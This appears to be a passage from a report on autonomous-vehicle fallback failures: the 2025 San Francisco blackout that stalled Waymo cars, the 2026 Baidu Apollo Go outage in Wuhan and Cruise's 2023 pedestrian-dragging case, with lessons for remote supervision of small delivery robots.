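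### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. At a dark signal, Waymo's cars stop and take turns with other traffic, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for answers.

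City officials and journalists have described the scale of the stalls differently. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". That figure must count stops rather than cars, because The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages in Waymo's own data but just over 800 Waymo cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. On average, each car stopped about twice. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) adds that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. Waymo had refused to give state regulators the number at a January hearing, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

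People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and the surge slowed the response to those calls too. An operator should therefore keep some staff for emergency calls who don't also handle requests from the machines.

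The stops alone don't seem enough to have overwhelmed Waymo's 70 or so agents. If each of the 1,593 stops had needed 90 seconds of help, the work would have totaled about 40 hours, or 34 minutes per agent. The requests must therefore have been more numerous than the stops, much slower to answer, or bunched into a short part of the evening. Some agents may also have been unable to take them. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to determine which of these happened.

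Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested two other possible causes soon after the blackout. The system that sorted and assigned requests may have handled the overload badly, or the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later statement about a backlog fits the first explanation better. If cars had also rejected advice, that ability, a safeguard against human error, would have made the surge worse, because each rejected answer takes up an agent's time and leaves the car where it was.

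Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request confirmation less often. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It can now alert the whole fleet to a power cut with one message instead of answering hundreds of separate requests. Its director of product management told the hearing that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

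Whether the remedy is safe depends on how often the agents had been correcting the cars. If they changed the car's decision in 1 check out of 1,000, they were mostly causing delay, but if they changed it in 1 out of 20, removing 1,000 checks could produce 50 wrong crossings. Waymo has not published that share. An operator of small robots should measure this share from past requests before copying the remedy, because a weaker on-board model probably needs correcting more often. Robots on a poor link might never receive the message about the power cut, so they would need a rule stored on board, such as assuming a power cut after three dark signals in a row.

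Critics wanted more than a software update. Koopman told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began, rather than that evening. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also proved too optimistic. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who led the hearing, also wanted Waymo to hire more people and be able to expand its workforce in an emergency.

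More staff would have shortened the queue, while an early suspension would have stopped it growing. Koopman also warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. If it also cut the mobile network, neither measure would help much, and the cars would have to clear the road without remote advice.

### A fault shared by a hundred cars

On the evening of 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began to receive reports of driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 cars. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000, so roughly a tenth of it stopped.

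Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles running into the backs of some of the cars. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer his repeated calls, and after half an hour a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". He could open the door but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after someone responded through its emergency button.

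But another passenger pressed the emergency button, reached a person within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). So at least some of the human support was still working, but it couldn't promptly restart or move all the cars.

The police gave only a preliminary cause, a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published 100 days later, states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with the remote computers and then stopped where they were, as they were programmed to do. FintecDaily reported that, as of early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. No one has explained why most of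 the fleet seems to have been unaffected.

If the unofficial account is right, the Wuhan failure was worse than San Francisco's in one respect, because the fault that stopped the cars also cut off the people whose job was to help them. In San Francisco, Waymo's agents could still answer, but too slowly. Hiring more supervisors would not fix a shared fault like the one in Wuhan.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that three national agencies met officials from cities with driverless vehicles and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. They also stopped issuing new licences, so no company could add driverless taxis or expand to another city. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that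 China had lifted the freeze by late July. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's suburbs in August.

A draft national standard completed in June deals with the suspected cause more directly. It requires the vehicle to work out a reasonable response using only its on-board system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This is demanding for a robot with little local compute, because a safe place to stop can be hard to recognise. A designer could reduce the work by storing a map of suitable stopping places, so the robot only has to reach the nearest one and check that it is free. An operator can test the result before launch by cutting the link to 20 robots at once and seeing where they end up.

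### Why one safe stop can become a hundred unsafe ones

A fallback that is safe for one machine can be unsafe for many. When one car stops on a road with two lanes in its direction, other drivers can go round it. If several cars stop side by side or behind one another, they may not be able to. Suppose each car that stops on a stretch of road is equally likely to be in either lane. The chance that they block both lanes is

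1 − 2 × (½)ⁿ

where n is the number of stopped cars. It is zero for one car, 50% for two and 94% for five. A resident of San Francisco counted five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his home during the blackout.

Smith points out that some of Waymo's stopped cars were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each request separately can't find that order. Recovery crews have to drive through the same congestion, and their delays keep the road blocked for longer.

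Companies usually test a fallback on one vehicle at a time, which can't reveal any of this. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe stopped state should exclude some stops. Smith also argues that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't may not qualify as fully responsible for its own fallback.

Ten of the delivery robots in the imaginary fleet could cause the same trouble by all stopping at one dropped kerb and blocking it for someone in a wheelchair. The operator could limit how many robots may wait at one corner and have the others stop earlier on their routes. The robots could keep to this limit without a working link to the depot by broadcasting their positions to one another over short-range radio, which takes very little computing power.

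### A fallback that injured someone

The vehicles in San Francisco and Wuhan stopped in the road when pulling over would have been better, but in an earlier case pulling over caused the harm.

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that its software wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over while she was trapped underneath. The taxi dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet) and caused severe injuries.

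Cruise had remote staff who looked at its cars after a collision. The Autopian quotes the company's interview notes, as reproduced by the law firm that Cruise later hired. One remote assistance operator saw the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and reported that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Neither stopped the car, and it isn't clear that they had time to.

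Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw, although it reconstructed nearly everything else about the accident. A company that records only what its vehicle's cameras capture will have the same problem, because the picture that reaches the supervisor may be late, blurred or incomplete. An operator should also store what reached the supervisor's screen, with the time of each frame. A narrow link carries little data, so the depot can store it.

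Cruise also told some regulators early on that the car had stopped after the impact, and left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors. According to Cruise, the firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, a full video for officials the day after the accident without pointing out what happened after the car stopped. It did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive. Smith (2024) cautions that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors.

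California's DMV withdrew Cruise's permits before the end of the month. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Fortune (2023) reports that the new software made them stay where they were after a similar collision. The company eventually ceased operations.

A Waymo car followed that approach after it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had walked to the side of the road and reported minor injuries, so the case was much less severe than Cruise's. But the order of events was right, because the car stayed still until a person had learned what had happened.

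A machine with a small model could use a simple version of this rule. If it touches anything, it stays still until a person has looked, and it doesn't try to work out what it hit. A bump sensor needs almost no computing power. The machine would sometimes block a pavement or a lane unnecessarily, but collisions rarely happen to many machines at once, so the obstructions would seldom add up as they did in Wuhan. If the link is down, someone on the spot must be able to tell the machine it may move.

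### What case reports leave out

Case reports are useful for showing how a failure happens. One showed that a car could stop correctly for a bus and then drive on because of one wrong word, which none of the experiments on shared decisions described earlier would have revealed. The NTSB's account of Tempe connects a staffing change, unwatched recordings and a braking rule, all of which a company might otherwise have reviewed in separate departments.

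The quality of the evidence varies widely. Independent investigators had the data for Tempe. Most of what is known about San Francisco comes from Waymo and from officials who could see only the streets, and Baidu has explained almost nothing. News coverage can also add errors. Luu read five stories about the Quinn Emanuel report, then skimmed the report itself, and thought that four of the writers had probably not read it.

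Even excellent case reports don't include rates. Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, but Austin's buses have cameras that photograph passing cars, while Atlanta relied on witnesses, so the difference may only reflect how violations were detected. Koopman estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He calls this a rough calculation. A firm one would need to include every bus that the cars passed or stopped for correctly.

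Case reports also leave out the failures that supervisors prevent. Suppose cars send agents 10,000 questions about school buses. Without help, the cars would have made the wrong choice in 500 cases, but with the agents' answers they make it in 100. The agents would have cut the number of violations by 400. Investigators could still find up to 100 violations in which a person took part, and a reader might conclude that the agents were the problem.

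An operator can count these cases itself if each machine records what it would have done without a supervisor's answer. A reviewer can then check a random sample of the requests where the answer changed the machine's decision, and count how often it prevented an error and how often it caused one.
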